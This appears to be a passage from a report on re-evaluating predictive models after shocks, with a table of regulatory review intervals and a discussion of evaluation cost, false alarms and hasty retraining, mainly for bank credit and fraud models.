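| Rule or policy | Time | Changes in the model | Changes in the world |
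|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011–2026) | At least yearly | Yes | Yes |
| SR 26-2 | No fixed interval | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Throughout the system's life | Older systems only after a significant redesign | Through their effect on performance |
| EU code of practice | Every 6 and 12 months | Yes | Through incidents, weakened safeguards and the developer's own conditions |
| US medical-device guidance | No | Yes, if planned | No |
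| Anthropic's policy | Every 3–6 months | Yes, for much more capable models | No specific condition |

### Cost, false alarms and hasty retraining

Testing too often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's original policy required evaluations every three months. Reviewing its first year under that policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had finished one round three days late and that the extra time had produced better evaluations. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, similarly argued that the six-monthly framework assessments in a draft of the EU code would divert safety researchers into producing redundant documents. The final code requires them every twelve months.

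This is a good argument against frequent full evaluations, but a weaker one against frequent small checks. Anthropic's evaluations are mainly meant to find out what a model could do in the worst case. That depends more on the model than on current events, so a longer gap between evaluations does less harm than it would for a demand-forecasting model. Reviewing a daily sample of 50 replies doesn't take up the same researchers' time.

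Staff time is a bigger problem when a shock triggers re-evaluation of every model at once. If a bank has 200 models and ten validation teams, and each full validation takes a team three weeks, the work would take 60 weeks. Burkhardt and colleagues recommend ranking models by how much the business depends on them and how badly the shock has affected them, then revisiting the ranking every few weeks. They report that in 2020 banks prioritized credit, pricing and market-risk models over fraud and marketing models. Given what happened to FICO's software, ranking fraud models lower seems a mistake, at least for quick checks. A bank can learn within days whether its fraud alerts are still right, while a full validation of a default model in April 2020 would have had almost no outcomes to use.

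Most alarms will be false because shocks are rare. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day produces about 18 in five years. If one real shock occurs in that time and the monitor catches it, only one alarm in 19 is real. An action is worth taking on the alarm alone if, in a real shock, it would prevent losses of more than about 19 times its cost. A €100 check easily meets that threshold, but a €60,000 validation would have to prevent about €1.2 million in losses. The bank should therefore do the check first and start the validation only if the check finds a problem.

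A false alarm also harms customers. If a lender stops automatic approvals for a week, some applicants miss a rent payment or lose a car they need for work. In a real crisis, even more people need to borrow. This is a reason to prefer fallback rules that reduce loan sizes or slow decisions over rules that refuse everyone.

The danger of hasty retraining is the best supported of these objections. Burkhardt and colleagues warned in September 2020 that government aid was keeping delinquencies artificially low, and that models using those figures could be too optimistic once the aid ended. Breeden later showed, using scores built on pandemic mortgages, that ranking also got worse.

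A re-evaluation may show that the operator should restrict the model, correct it temporarily, or leave it alone rather than retrain it. Fast corrections make sense where outcomes are known quickly, as with the French load model, because the operator soon finds out if a correction has stopped working. A lender that waits a year for outcomes should keep using the old model and run any retrained version alongside it, without letting the new version make decisions. The lender should also test the new version on data from before the shock, since similar conditions may return.

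Burkhardt and colleagues describe a North American bank that gave its decision makers two models for forecasting losses without relying on the low delinquency figures. One added current data on payments and government aid to the original model, although the bank expected it to be less accurate, especially over the longer term. The other was simpler and estimated total losses under different economic scenarios, but not losses by type of customer.
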